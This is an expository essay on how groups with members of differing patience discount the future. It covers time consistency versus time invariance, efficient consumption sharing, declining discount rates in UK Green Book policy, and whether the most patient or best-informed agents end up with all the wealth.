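On the forward-looking measure, a person's welfare on Tuesday counts only her discounted utility from Tuesday onwards, and a planner who uses the formula really does shift weight from Constantine to Patience. On the lifetime measure, her welfare always includes all her utility from day 0 onwards, discounted back to day 0. On Tuesday, Constantine's lifetime utility is what he got on Monday plus 0.5 times the value of his future as he sees it on Tuesday, and Patience's is what she got on Monday plus 0.8 times the value of hers.

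Suppose the planner gives these two lifetime totals equal weight every day. By Tuesday, Monday's utilities are fixed and cannot affect her choice. That leaves 0.5 times Constantine's welfare from Tuesday onward plus 0.8 times Patience's, so their weights are in the ratio 38% to 62%. She makes the same choices as a planner who uses forward-looking welfare and shifting weights, but she has treated the two members equally throughout.

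The members' choices cannot show which measure is right. Constantine ranks future streams the same way on both measures, because adding a fixed past and multiplying by a positive number do not change a ranking. The household's choices do not help either, since both descriptions of the planner predict the same ones. The ambiguity also applies to a planner with constant weights. She treats the members the same every day on the forward-looking measure, but on the lifetime measure she divides each member's weight by that member's discount factor once a day, so by Tuesday Constantine has 62% of the weight and Patience 38%.

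The members' choices also give no reason to prefer time consistency to time invariance for the group, since each member's preferences have both properties. Millner and Heal conclude that the choice between the two is an ethical one. The lifetime measure makes time consistency more attractive when people care about how well each member has done over a whole period. But the complaint about Tuesday remains, since the measure discounts Tuesday back to Monday at Constantine's own rate and so halves his Tuesday utility because of how he felt on Monday.

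### Why should the first day decide?

The formula needs a day 0, and the choice of day can change what the household does, even if its members' preferences and the offer stay the same. If the household begins planning on Sunday with equal weights, Constantine's weight falls to 38% on Monday and the household waits for the 15 units. If it begins on Monday with equal weights, it takes the 10 units. A planner who begins on Sunday could get the second result by giving Constantine 62% that day, which the formula turns into 50% on Monday. The dispute is therefore about which day should have the weights that people consider fair.

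Monday's planner sets the weights for all later planners, so Tuesday's planner cannot decide how much Constantine matters. This control is harmless for a single person with a constant discount factor, because she would reach the same ranking if she started afresh on Tuesday. The household's ranking would change, because a planner who weighed its members equally on Tuesday would take the 10 units. She might well ask why she should follow Monday's weights instead.

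A related worry concerns fairness between generations. Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness. They applied Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining individual rankings into a social one to an endless series of generations and added stationarity. The first generation then becomes a dictator. Bossert and Suzumura (2019), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. Some rules do if each generation cares only about what happens in its own period, but they give the first generation strong dictatorial powers. When Bossert and Suzumura replaced stationarity with a version they consider more suitable, the only rules left let the first generation decide, consult the second where the first is indifferent, and continue in that order. *Impossibility results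 in the axiomatic theory of intertemporal choice* concludes that no constant discount factor is fair under such assumptions, however close to 1 it is.

These theorems do not directly apply to Millner and Heal's household, because they all require some form of stationarity, which the household lacks. Its first day also does not dictate in the theorems' sense, because although Monday's planner fixes how much each member counts, Constantine and Patience both have some influence on every later day. The general worry still remains, since any time-consistent group must rank its remaining options on later days as it ranked them on the first.

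### Lasting groups and successive generations

Millner and Heal answer that it depends on who is in the group. They imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Both are equally rich, single and childless, but Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner divides the money equally and lets each twin spend her share as she likes. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of hers. A time-consistent planner lets each twin keep what she has left. A time-invariant planner sees the same two women, only ten years older, so she divides the remaining money equally again, which gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada.

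Suppose Ada's discount factor is 0.5 per decade, Bertha's is 0.8, and each twin starts with 100 units of money. If utility is the logarithm of spending, money earns no interest and the twins live for ever, Ada spends half of what she has in each decade and Bertha spends a fifth. After ten years Ada has 50 units left and Bertha has 80. A planner would choose the equal division at the start if she weighted Ada's and Bertha's welfare 5 to 2. If she keeps those weights after ten years, as the time-invariant planner does, she divides the remaining 130 units equally, so each twin gets 65 and Bertha loses 15. If she follows the formula instead, the weights become 2.5 for Ada and 1.6 for Bertha, and the best division gives Ada 50 and Bertha 80, which is what they already have.

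Millner and Heal expect most people to think that Ada should take responsibility for her spending and that Bertha should not lose out for being careful. They suggest two reasons for this view. People may still get some utility from remembering past consumption, which their choices about the future cannot reveal. Or the day of the bequest may matter ethically in itself, which would make it a natural day 0 rather than an arbitrary one. The same could be true of the day on which a couple pool their savings or partners found a firm.

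The example supports the formula less well than it first seems to, because the formula depends on the date and the twins' discount factors but not on what either has spent. If Ada wasted a further 30 units in the first decade, she would have 20 left, and a planner with weights of 2.5 and 1.6 would divide the remaining 100 units into about 38 for Ada and 62 for Bertha. Bertha would bear part of the loss. Under the formula, Ada bears the consequences of her own spending only as long as both twins keep to their original plans.

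The argument from responsibility does not apply to a common stream. Constantine and Patience got the same utility from Monday, so he has had nothing extra that could justify giving him a lower weight on Tuesday. The only reason to lower it is that on Monday he cared less about Tuesday than she did.

Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, considers people whose preferences cannot be compared on a common scale. Even if they all have the same time preferences, the Pareto principle and time consistency conflict with a rule that society must reduce inequality regardless of the past. Miyagishima rejects that rule because it ignores responsibility for past choices, and proposes a form of equity that takes the past into account and is compatible with time consistency.

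In Millner and Heal's other example, a country discovers an oil field that will last for generations and invests the proceeds in public goods that benefit all citizens equally. Some citizens favour a high discount rate between generations and others a low one, and the citizens alive at any time decide how much oil to extract. Suppose each generation has equal numbers of both types, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per generation. If every generation weighs the two opinions equally, the country reverses its plan as the household did. Each generation wants its children to leave 15 units for the grandchildren rather than take 10 themselves, but the children take the 10.

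For a country, Millner and Heal expect time invariance to describe events better, provided that the mix of opinions stays the same from one generation to the next. Past and future citizens have no voice in the decision, so nobody insists on the old weights. They do not claim that a country ought to behave this way. It could plan consistently by adding up the private lifetime utilities of everyone, whenever they are born, with weights chosen on ethical grounds. But current citizens would have to set aside their own views about how much future generations matter, and Millner and Heal doubt that they would.

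Most governments that plan over several decades must consider both living and unborn people, since many of today's citizens will still be alive when a power station opens, while many of its users will not yet have been born. The longer the plan, the weaker the case for asking later citizens to accept weights based on the patience of earlier ones. A government that starts afresh with the opinions of whoever is alive has the constant weights of Jackson and Yariv's utilitarian planner, so it can reverse its plans.

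## What discount rate does a group have when it can divide consumption among its members?

Families, business partners and whole economies can usually divide consumption among their members, so the impatient ones can consume more early on and the patient ones more later. The group's discount rate then depends on how much each member consumes at each date. Constantine and Patience share one stream of consumption, so their planner cannot give him more this year and her more later.

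Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, derive the discount rate of any group that divides its consumption efficiently. They had reason to expect members' rates to differ widely, because a study they cite, by Warner and Pleeter, found rates between 0 and 70% a year among American servicemen.

### An efficient division

Suppose two sisters own a farm that yields 100 units of income every year forever. They cannot store or invest the income, so they consume all of it each year. They get the same utility from the same consumption, but the patient sister discounts utility at 1% a year and the impatient sister at 5%.

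If the sisters split every year's income equally, they could both gain by trading. A unit in 20 years is worth about 0.82 units today to the patient sister and about 0.37 to the impatient one, so the patient sister could give the other 0.6 units today in return for one unit in 20 years. A division is Pareto-efficient if no such trade is left, so that nobody can gain without someone else losing.

Every efficient division maximises a weighted sum of the members' lifetime utilities, with weights λᵢ that stay fixed from the start. At each date t it satisfies

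λᵢ e^(−ρᵢt) u′ᵢ(cᵢ) = w(t) for every member i

Here ρᵢ is member i's discount rate, cᵢ is her consumption at date t and u′ᵢ(cᵢ) is her marginal utility. The left side is how much the sum rises if member i gets one more unit at date t. If it were larger for one sister than for the other, the group could raise the sum by moving some consumption to her. In an efficient division it is therefore the same for everyone, and w(t) is this common value.

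Suppose the sisters have a constant relative risk aversion of 2, so marginal utility is 1/c² and a 1% rise in consumption lowers it by about 2%. If the weights are equal, both sisters start with 50 units. After t years, the condition requires the patient sister to consume e^(0.02t) times as much as the impatient one. In year 100 this ratio is about 7.4, so the patient sister gets 88 units and the impatient one 12.

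### The group's rate is a weighted average

When income is constant, the group's discount rate is the rate at which w(t) falls. To calculate it, Gollier and Zeckhauser use each member's *tolerance for consumption fluctuations*, T = −u′/u″. If her consumption rises by 1% of T, her marginal utility falls by about 1%. Tolerance is the inverse of absolute risk aversion, although the model has no uncertainty. Each sister's tolerance is half her consumption, so each starts with a tolerance of 25.

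In the efficiency condition, each member's left side must fall at the group's rate, R. It falls at the rate ρᵢ because she discounts, and by a further amount if her consumption is rising, since this lowers her marginal utility. The further amount is the yearly change in her consumption divided by Tᵢ. Rearranging gives

yearly change in cᵢ = Tᵢ(R − ρᵢ)

A member's consumption therefore rises as long as her own rate is below the group's. The sisters' total income is constant, so these changes must add up to zero. This requires

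R = ΣTᵢρᵢ / ΣTᵢ

The group's rate is an average of the members' rates, weighted by their tolerance.

Tolerance matters because it determines how much consumption each member gives up when the group invests. If the sisters invested 10 units of this year's income, an efficient division would take more of the 10 from the sister who minded the change less. Gollier and Zeckhauser describe an extreme case in which the patient member has no tolerance and insists on the same consumption every year. The impatient member then absorbs every change in the group's income, so the group's discount rate equals hers.

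| Year | Patient sister's consumption | Impatient sister's consumption | Group's rate in that year | Average rate since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 3.0% | – |
| 25 | 62 | 38 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 73 | 27 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 98 | 2 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

In year 100, the patient sister's tolerance is 44 and the impatient one's is 6, so the group's discount rate between that year and the next is (44 × 1% + 6 × 5%)/50, or about 1.5%. To value a benefit in year 100 from today, the group needs the average rate over the century, which is 2.1%. At that rate, a unit in year 100 is worth about 0.12 units today, compared with 0.05 at a constant 3%.

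If the sisters could not trade and always consumed 50 units each, they would be in the same position as Constantine and Patience, and the group's rate in year 100 would be about 1.1%. Being able to divide income slows the fall in the group's rate here because the sisters dislike large changes in consumption. With relative risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), the rate would fall as fast as with a common stream, and with lower risk aversion it would fall faster.

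### Why the rate falls with the horizon

A given gain or loss usually matters less to people with more to spend. Economists call this decreasing absolute risk aversion, and it means tolerance rises with consumption. Over time, the patient sister's consumption and tolerance rise while the impatient sister's fall, so the average discount rate moves towards the patient sister's.

Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that the group's discount rate falls with the horizon if every member has a constant discount rate and decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that risk tolerance rises with consumption. The proof does not depend on whether patient members are more risk-tolerant than impatient ones. The result also holds if the members' own rates fall with the horizon. If members had constant rates but their risk tolerance fell with consumption, the group's rate would rise with the horizon.

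When members have the same constant relative risk aversion γ, as the sisters do, the group's discount rate falls each year by the tolerance-weighted variance of the members' rates, divided by γ. The sisters' rates are initially 2 percentage points above and below the average, so the variance is 0.0004 and the group's rate falls by about 0.02 percentage points a year. If all members have the same rate, the variance is zero and the group keeps that rate.

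The exception is constant tolerance. If each sister's tolerance stayed at 25, the group's rate would stay at 3% until the impatient sister had no consumption left. She would lose half a unit every year, so this would happen after 100 years.

The group's rate can also fall abruptly. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, two people with rates of 5% and 20% have a relative risk aversion of only 0.1, so they hardly mind large swings in consumption. The impatient person consumes nearly everything at first, and the patient person consumes nearly everything later. The group's rate stays close to 20% for several years, then drops to about 5% around year nine. Behavioural economists use a similar step, from a high rate for the near future to a low one after it, to describe present-biased individuals.

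In another example, a large population has discount rates averaging 5%, with many people at low rates and progressively fewer at higher ones. Everyone has a relative risk aversion of 2, and the group gives more weight to impatient people, whose heavy discounting would otherwise make their lifetime utility count for less. The group's discount rate in year t is then 3/(t + 40), which is 7.5% today, 5% in year 20 and about 2.1% in year 100. The group's rate starts above the average because impatient people consume more at first. Someone with a rate of 5% consumes more each year until year 20, when the group's rate falls to 5%, and less each year after that.

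These groups cannot save, but Heal and Millner model one that manages a stock, such as capital or a fishery, and decides how much to consume in total. If all members have the same constant relative risk aversion, the formula for the group's rate stays the same however the stock grows. With other utility functions, one can describe the group's saving by a representative agent, an imagined single person who would save as the group does. If this agent has the members' common utility function, her discount rate can lie outside the range of theirs. Heal and Millner simulate an economy with members whose discount rates are 2% and 4%, in which her rate starts above 4%. In the long run it approaches the lowest rate in the group.

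### Ownership and income

The sisters can reach an efficient division without a planner if they can trade consumption at any future date for consumption today. Each will trade until the rate at which she is willing to exchange the two equals the market rate, which satisfies the efficiency condition. Economists call markets that allow all such trades complete. *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2003) shows that the market interest rate in an economy without growth equals the group's discount rate. With growth, interest rates are higher, because people who expect to be richer need a reward for saving.

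The weights now depend on how much of the farm each sister owns. The sisters would start with equal consumption only if the patient one owned about 71% of it. If each owned half, the impatient sister would borrow against her later income and start with 69 units, leaving 31 for her sister. The group's rate would be 3.8% at the start and 1.9% in year 100, compared with 3% and 1.5% in the table. A group's rate therefore depends on how its members share the income as well as on their preferences.

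The group's discount rate can also depend on its total income. Richer economies often seem more patient. Gollier and Zeckhauser find that this could happen even if no individual became more patient as she got richer, provided the patient members' tolerance rises faster with consumption than the impatient members' does. More of any extra income then goes to patient members, and their discount rates get more weight in the group's rate.

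In their example, a patient person has a discount rate of 5% and a relative risk aversion of 1, and an impatient person has a discount rate of 20% and a relative risk aversion of 10. With equal weights, the group's initial rate is about 10% with 1 unit to share, 6.4% with 2 and 5.6% with 4. If the impatient person were the more tolerant one, the group would become less patient as it got richer. Income is guaranteed to have no effect on the group's rate only if everyone's tolerance rises in a straight line with consumption and at the same speed, as the sisters' does. The model does not show whether wealth makes countries more patient or the reverse.

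### A falling rate without a change of mind

The group's rate falls from 3% for this year to 1.5% for year 100. A similar-looking pattern made Constantine and Patience's household reverse its plans, but Gollier and Zeckhauser wrote in 2003 that a falling group rate "in no way implies that the group faces a time consistency problem".

Suppose the sisters sign contracts in year 0 for the whole division in the table. In year 50 the patient sister receives 73 units and the impatient one 27. The impatient sister would like more, but she has already sold it, and neither sister wants to change the terms on which she trades consumption between later years. The rest of the plan is still efficient, although it now corresponds to new weights, about 88% for the patient sister and 12% for the impatient one, which match Millner and Heal's formula. The rate for year 100 is still 1.5%.

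The plan fails if someone starts it over at a later date, as the planner who redivided Ada and Bertha's money did. Restoring equal weights in year 50 would give each sister 50 units, raise that year's rate from 2.1% to 3% and raise the rate for year 100 from 1.5% to 2.1%. Heal and Millner find it disturbing that such a revision rewards impatience and penalises patience.

They also show that the original plan is *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that the group can never later find another plan that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If it could, the same change would have improved the plan in year 0, and the plan would not have been efficient. A group that changes its division only by unanimous agreement therefore keeps to the plan. Heal and Millner still call the plan time-inconsistent because they have in mind a planner who applies the same weights afresh at each date. Gollier and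 Zeckhauser have in mind members who hold contracts, so the two pairs do not really disagree.

### Weitzman's average of economists' opinions

A group's discount rate can also fall over time because people disagree about which rate is correct. For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what real interest rate (the rate after inflation) governments should use to value projects to counter climate change. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3%.

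Weitzman averages the discount factors that these rates imply, not the rates. Suppose one economist favours 1% and another 7%, which also gives a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%. A unit in 100 years is worth about 0.37 units today at 1% and less than 0.001 at 7%. The average is about 0.18, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. The economist who favours 7% has almost no influence on the value of the distant future, because her discount factor for it is close to zero.

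For the full range of answers, Weitzman fitted a gamma distribution, a curve that allows only positive rates and has a long tail of high ones. If the mean is m and the standard deviation is s, the rate for year t is

R(t) = m / (1 + s²t/m)

When the mean is 4% and the standard deviation is 3%, the group's rate starts at 4% and falls to about 2.6% in year 25 and 1.2% in year 100. A benefit in year 100 is worth almost seven times as much today as it would be at a constant 4%.

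Heal and Millner get the same formula for a group that divides its consumption efficiently, if the members have logarithmic utility and their weights follow the same gamma distribution. So we cannot tell from the formula whether the rates are tastes or opinions. The sisters' rates are tastes, and neither sister would change hers if she learned the other's. Weitzman's economists gave opinions about what governments should do, and he treats the spread of their answers as uncertainty about the right rate.

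An answer of 4% also combines several judgements. One economist may give it because they think people are impatient, and another because they think future generations will be rich and benefit less from an extra unit of consumption. Drupp et al. (2015) therefore asked 197 experts separately about impatience, economic growth and how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. Only the question about impatience corresponds to the sisters' discount rates, and even the answer to that can be a judgement about policy rather than a personal taste.

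The result depends on whether the economists' answers are forecasts or tastes. If the economists were all estimating one unknown number with independent errors, more answers would make the average more reliable. With 2,160 answers and a standard deviation of 3%, the uncertainty about the average would be only about 0.06 percentage points, and Weitzman's formula would give a rate of almost exactly 4% even in year 100. Economists read the same research, so their errors are surely not independent, but a rate based on their forecasts should still fall more slowly than Weitzman's. If the answers are tastes, asking more people does not reduce the differences between them, and the full spread should count.

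Weitzman's rule averages a project's present value across the possible interest rates to get its expected net present value. In *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier (2016) shows that, within the standard theory of discounted expected utility, no set of social preferences supports this rule in general. The rule ignores why interest rates are uncertain. If rates turn out high because the economy grows fast, people will be richer and the project's benefits will be worth less to them.

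### Which governments use falling rates

*Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2014) traces the declining rates in public policy to Weitzman's expected net present value argument. The United Kingdom was the first to adopt them, in 2003, and many other governments followed. In 2016, Gollier listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway as users of Weitzman's rule.

The British rates are in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to assessing public spending. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* still had a short-term rate of 3.5%, falling to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. The Treasury had by then commissioned an independent review, which Mark Freeman and Ben Groom delivered on 30 June 2026. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* recommends lower rates that also fall less steeply.

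| Years from today | Earlier rate | Rate the review recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

Each of these rates applies to a single year, like those in the fourth column of the sisters' table, so valuing a distant benefit means combining the rates for all the years until it arrives. A benefit of £1 million in year 100 is worth about £51,000 today under the earlier schedule and about £78,000 under the recommended one. For years beyond 125, the review recommends a full analysis of each project's effects on welfare instead of a standard rate.

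Differences in patience do not explain the fall. The review starts from the Ramsey rule, in which the discount rate equals the rate of pure impatience plus expected consumption growth times a multiplier for how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. It uses an impatience rate of 0.5%, growth of 1.5% and a multiplier of 1.25, then subtracts 0.5 percentage points for the chance of economic disasters, which gives 1.875%. After comparing this with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, Freeman and Groom settle on 2% and add 1 percentage point for the risk of public projects.

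The discount rate falls with the horizon because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in the long run. Many of the people Freeman and Groom surveyed expect growth in consumption per person to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The ordinary ups and downs in British consumption since 1830 are too small and short-lived to justify much of a fall in the rate, but lasting changes in growth could justify a fall of about 0.75 percentage points over 100 years. The earlier schedule used older models and historical American interest rates.

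Freeman and Groom recognise disagreement about impatience, since they consider both 0 and 0.5% plausible. They recommend choosing 0.5% and no longer testing projects at 0. For projects that affect several generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can debate fairness separately. This is one way to defend a single social rate without trying to combine citizens' preferences.

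The University of York (2026) reports that the government has lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. The Treasury published its formal response to the review on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

An official schedule like this can produce the reversals that the sisters' contracts prevent, because officials count the years from the date of each assessment. Suppose that in 2026 an official considers paying £100 million in 2060 for a benefit of £102.75 million in 2061. These dates are more than 30 years away, so the recommended rate between them is 2.5% and the project passes. In 2036 the same dates are less than 30 years away, so the rate is 3% and the project fails. Unexpectedly fast growth between 2026 and 2036 could give the government a good reason to reconsider, but the schedule would reverse the decision even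 if nobody had learned anything new about growth.

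## Does the most patient member end up with everything?

By year 200, the patient sister consumes 98 of the farm's 100 units and the impatient one consumes 2. Neither has broken a contract or changed her mind. The same shift happens in any group that makes an efficient plan, keeps to it and has one member who is more patient than the rest. How much it matters depends on how long the group lasts and what its members can trade.

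### How fast the weights drift

In an efficient plan with starting weights w₁ and w₂, the ratio between two members' weights after t periods is

(w₁ / w₂) × (δ₁ / δ₂)ᵗ

Each period multiplies this ratio by δ₁/δ₂. For Patience and Constantine the multiplier is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If they start with equal weights, Patience has more than 90% of the total after five periods.

With typical yearly discount rates, the drift is much slower. If two members have rates of 1% and 3%, the ratio of the patient member's weight to the other's grows by about 2% a year and doubles every 35 years. If they start with equal weights, the patient member has 90% of the total after about 110 years.

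Consumption can move more slowly still. If all members have the same constant relative risk aversion γ, Alcalá shows that they share consumption in proportion to their weights raised to the power 1/γ. With γ = 2, a 9 to 1 division of consumption requires weights of 81 to 1, so the patient member gets 90% of consumption only after about 220 years. From an equal start, the number of years she needs to reach a share s is

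γ × ln(s / (1 − s)) / (difference between the two discount rates)

The table applies this to rates of 1% and 3%. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), consumption shares equal the weights.

| Years | Patient member's weight | Her share of consumption, γ = 2 | Her share of consumption, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 69% | 60% | 54% |
| 110 | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| 220 | 99% | 90% | 71% |
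| 440 | over 99.9% | 99% | 85% |

Over the 40 years that a marriage or business partnership might last, the drift is noticeable but modest. It becomes overwhelming only in families, funds and states that last for centuries, or when members' discount rates are much further apart.

Alcalá finds that the most patient member takes everything only in the limit, because the impatient member's weight never reaches zero in finite time. In a larger group, a member of middling patience gains on less patient members and loses ground to more patient ones, so her share can rise for a while before it falls. If two members are equally patient and nobody is more patient, the ratio between their weights never changes and they end up sharing everything.

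A need for minimum consumption also limits the drift. Suppose a group has 100 units a year, each of its two members must have 20, and γ = 2 applies to whatever they consume above this minimum. After 220 years, the patient member has 90% of the remaining 60 units, so she consumes 74 units in total and the impatient member consumes 26.

### Who ends up owning the capital?

The idea is older than the theory of efficient groups. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory of optimal saving, conjectured that differences in patience would eventually split society into two classes, with patient households owning all the capital.

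A household with a discount rate ρ that can save or borrow at an interest rate r changes its consumption by (r − ρ)/γ a year. If r is 2% and γ is 2, a household with a discount rate of 1% raises its consumption by 0.5% a year, and one with a rate of 3% cuts it by 0.5% a year. The economist Takashi Hayashi explains that, at a constant interest rate, the wealth of some households shrinks to nothing or to a subsistence level, while that of the others grows without limit.

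In a whole economy, the interest rate cannot stay constant, because capital becomes more abundant as patient households save, and its return falls. The return stops falling when it equals the lowest discount rate, here 1%, because the most patient household is then content to keep the capital it has. A household with a discount rate of 3% has no reason to save at that return.

Becker (1980) formalized this argument in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. His households live forever, discount at different constant rates, earn wages and may not borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that an economy of this type has only one steady state and reaches it from any starting point. They also prove that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time,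 unlike in Alcalá's model, where the others' share reaches zero only in the limit.

An impatient household that loses all its capital can still consume, because it still earns wages. Suppose wages make up 70% of the economy's income, capital earns the other 30%, and two households do equal amounts of work. In the steady state, the impatient household consumes 35% of the economy's income and the patient one consumes 65%.

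The impatient household keeps this 35% because it cannot borrow. If it could, it would borrow against its future wages to consume more today. In *An Integration of Equilibrium Theory and Turnpike Theory* (1982), Truman Bewley studied an economy that allows this. Consumers live forever and can trade in advance for goods at any future date, limited only by the value of their lifetime income. In the long run, only the most patient consumers consume anything. Such markets divide consumption efficiently, so the fixed weights and the geometric drift apply to them too. A ban on borrowing protects impatient people's later consumption, but it makes them worse off by their own judgement at the start.

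Becker's result also depends on the details of his model. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* lets households borrow against their wages for the next two periods and gives an example in which the economy alternates between two states forever. The economy can also fail to converge in versions without borrowing, so Mitra and Sorger's convergence result does not hold in every form of the model.

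Population growth can change who owns the capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, a recent working paper by Bouché and Pakhnin, adds newcomers who live forever but arrive with no wealth, and whose interests the existing households ignore. The economy then has a single steady state in per-person terms, in which either the most patient households own everything, as Ramsey expected, or some less patient ones hold capital too. Newcomers dilute the capital stock, which can keep the return on capital above the lowest discount rate and make saving worthwhile for slightly less patient households.

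In 1984 Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey avoided the extreme outcome by assuming that people become less patient as they consume more. People who are getting richer then save more slowly, and wealth can settle into a division where everyone has some. Alcalá notes that economists have criticised this assumption on empirical and theoretical grounds.

### When a better forecast beats patience

These models assume that everyone knows the future. When the future is uncertain, people with different forecasts can also gain or lose wealth by betting against each other, and a patient person with bad forecasts may lose what she saves.

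In 1964 Paul Cootner argued that traders who forecast share prices better than others would accumulate wealth until their forecasts dominated the price. Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) calls this the market selection hypothesis and surveys attempts to prove it. Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) shows that when traders are equally patient and some forecast correctly, only the correct forecasters survive in the long run. Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extends this result to every efficient division of consumption in an economy whose total income stays between fixed limits.

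To see how wealth moves, suppose that each year is equally likely to be wet or dry and that two traders with logarithmic utility have equal wealth. One knows the true odds, and the other thinks the chance of a wet year is 70%. Each can buy claims that pay one unit in a wet year and others that pay one unit in a dry year. Because their utility is logarithmic, they divide their savings between the two claims in proportion to their beliefs. The price of the wet-year claim is then their average estimate of the chance of a wet year, weighted by savings, which is about 0.6.

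In a wet year, the mistaken trader's savings grow by about 17% (0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17) and the informed trader's shrink by about 17% (0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83). In a dry year, the mistaken trader's savings shrink by 25% and the informed trader's grow by 25%. After one wet year and one dry year, the ratio of the informed trader's savings to the mistaken trader's has risen by about 19%, since (0.5/0.7) × (0.5/0.3) ≈ 1.19. The mistaken trader falls behind because her losses are larger than her gains and happen just as often.

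The average yearly loss from a wrong belief is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler distance, between the true probabilities p and the trader's probabilities q. It is the sum over all possible states of p × ln(p/q), which is zero if the trader is right and positive otherwise. Blume and Easley combine it with patience in a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs

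A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually consumes almost nothing. When income is bounded, risk aversion affects only how quickly this happens, because a trader's share must shrink to zero whenever the ratio of their marginal utility to another trader's grows without limit.

The next table adds a difference in patience to the example. The mistaken trader has a discount rate of 1%, and the informed one has 3%. Without mistakes, the patient trader would gain about 2% a year on the other.

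| Patient trader's belief in a wet year | Her average yearly loss from errors | Who survives | Years for the survivor to reach 90% of consumption at the average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0 | Patient | 110 |
| 55% | 0.5% | Patient | 150 |
| 60% | 2.0% | Impatient | 2,700 |
| 65% | 4.7% | Impatient | 80 |
| 70% | 8.7% | Impatient | 33 |

An advantage of two percentage points in patience offsets roughly the error of believing 60% instead of 50%. If the error is larger, the less patient but better informed trader survives. Long-run prices reflect the survivor's beliefs, so the price of a wet-year claim can stay wrong if the mistaken trader is patient enough. In the 55% row, it settles at 0.55.

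The speeds in the table are averages, and luck can outweigh them for a long time. In the 60% row, the ratio between the two traders drifts by less than 0.1% a year on average, but each season moves it up or down by about a fifth. So for tens of thousands of years, chance would decide who was richer.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model where investors disagree about the economy's average growth rate. Among investors with the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive, but selection is extremely slow, and a slight difference in preferences can reverse it. Suppose our two traders both have a discount rate of 3%, and one of them wrongly thinks a wet year has a 55% chance. Her consumption would take over 400 years to fall from half of the total to a tenth. If her discount rate were 2%, she would eventually consume almost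 everything.

Traders may also correct wrong beliefs over time, while their patience in these models stays fixed. Blume and Easley consider traders who update their beliefs after each observation. If the traders are equally patient and can all learn the truth, those who must estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly and disappear. But the disadvantage of slow learning grows only with the logarithm of time, while the advantage of patience grows in proportion to time. A patient trader who starts badly informed but keeps learning will therefore overtake an impatient one who knew the truth from the start.

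#### Growth brings risk aversion back

In Blume and Easley's model with a growing economy, the index has a third term. If total income grows at a rate g and each trader has her own constant relative risk aversion γ, the survivor is the trader with the lowest value of

discount rate + γ × g + relative entropy of beliefs

Yan's index has the same three ingredients, patience, accuracy and relative risk aversion, and the lowest index survives there too.

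Blume and Easley stress that the extra term would matter even if there were no risk, because γ also measures how much a person dislikes uneven consumption over time. Someone with a high γ who expects to be richer later would rather have some of that money now, so growth makes her behave as if she were less patient.

Suppose two traders have correct beliefs, but one has a discount rate of 1% and γ = 3, and the other has a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1. The trader with the lower total of discount rate plus γ times growth ends up with almost everything. If the economy grows 1.5% a year, the totals are 5.5% and 4.5%, so the less patient trader wins. If growth were below 1%, the more patient trader would win. In a shrinking economy, a high γ is an advantage, because someone who dislikes uneven consumption saves for the lean years.

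#### When several people tie

Traders with different patience can have the same survival index, since the less patient one may make up for it with more accurate beliefs. When they tie in the two-state example, neither has an advantage on average, so each repeatedly comes to own almost everything and then loses nearly all of it. Prices swing with their shares of wealth and never settle.

With at least four possible states, a trader who ties for the highest index may still disappear. Blume and Easley prove that she almost surely does if her beliefs, measured by log-odds, lie in the interior of the range spanned by the others' beliefs. This can happen even if her beliefs are exactly right, because whatever sequence of states occurs, some trader with more extreme beliefs gains more than she does.

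### Markets and preferences that break the pattern

Accurate and patient people win in these models because they can bet against everyone who disagrees with them. Blume and Easley give an example in which they cannot. In every period, two equally patient traders buy the only available asset from a third person. Each unit invested returns 2 units. One trader knows this, but the other always expects 3. Both have a relative risk aversion of one half, which makes people save more when they expect a higher return. The informed trader saves a quarter of his wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths.

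The optimist's mistake makes him save more, as extra patience would. Both traders earn the same actual return, so his wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 each period relative to the informed trader's. If the two start with equal wealth, the informed trader has about 12% of their combined wealth after five periods and 2.5% after nine. With a relative risk aversion above 1, the same mistake would make the optimist save less, and his share would shrink toward zero instead. If the informed trader could sell claims that paid out only when the return was 3, he would take the optimist's money.

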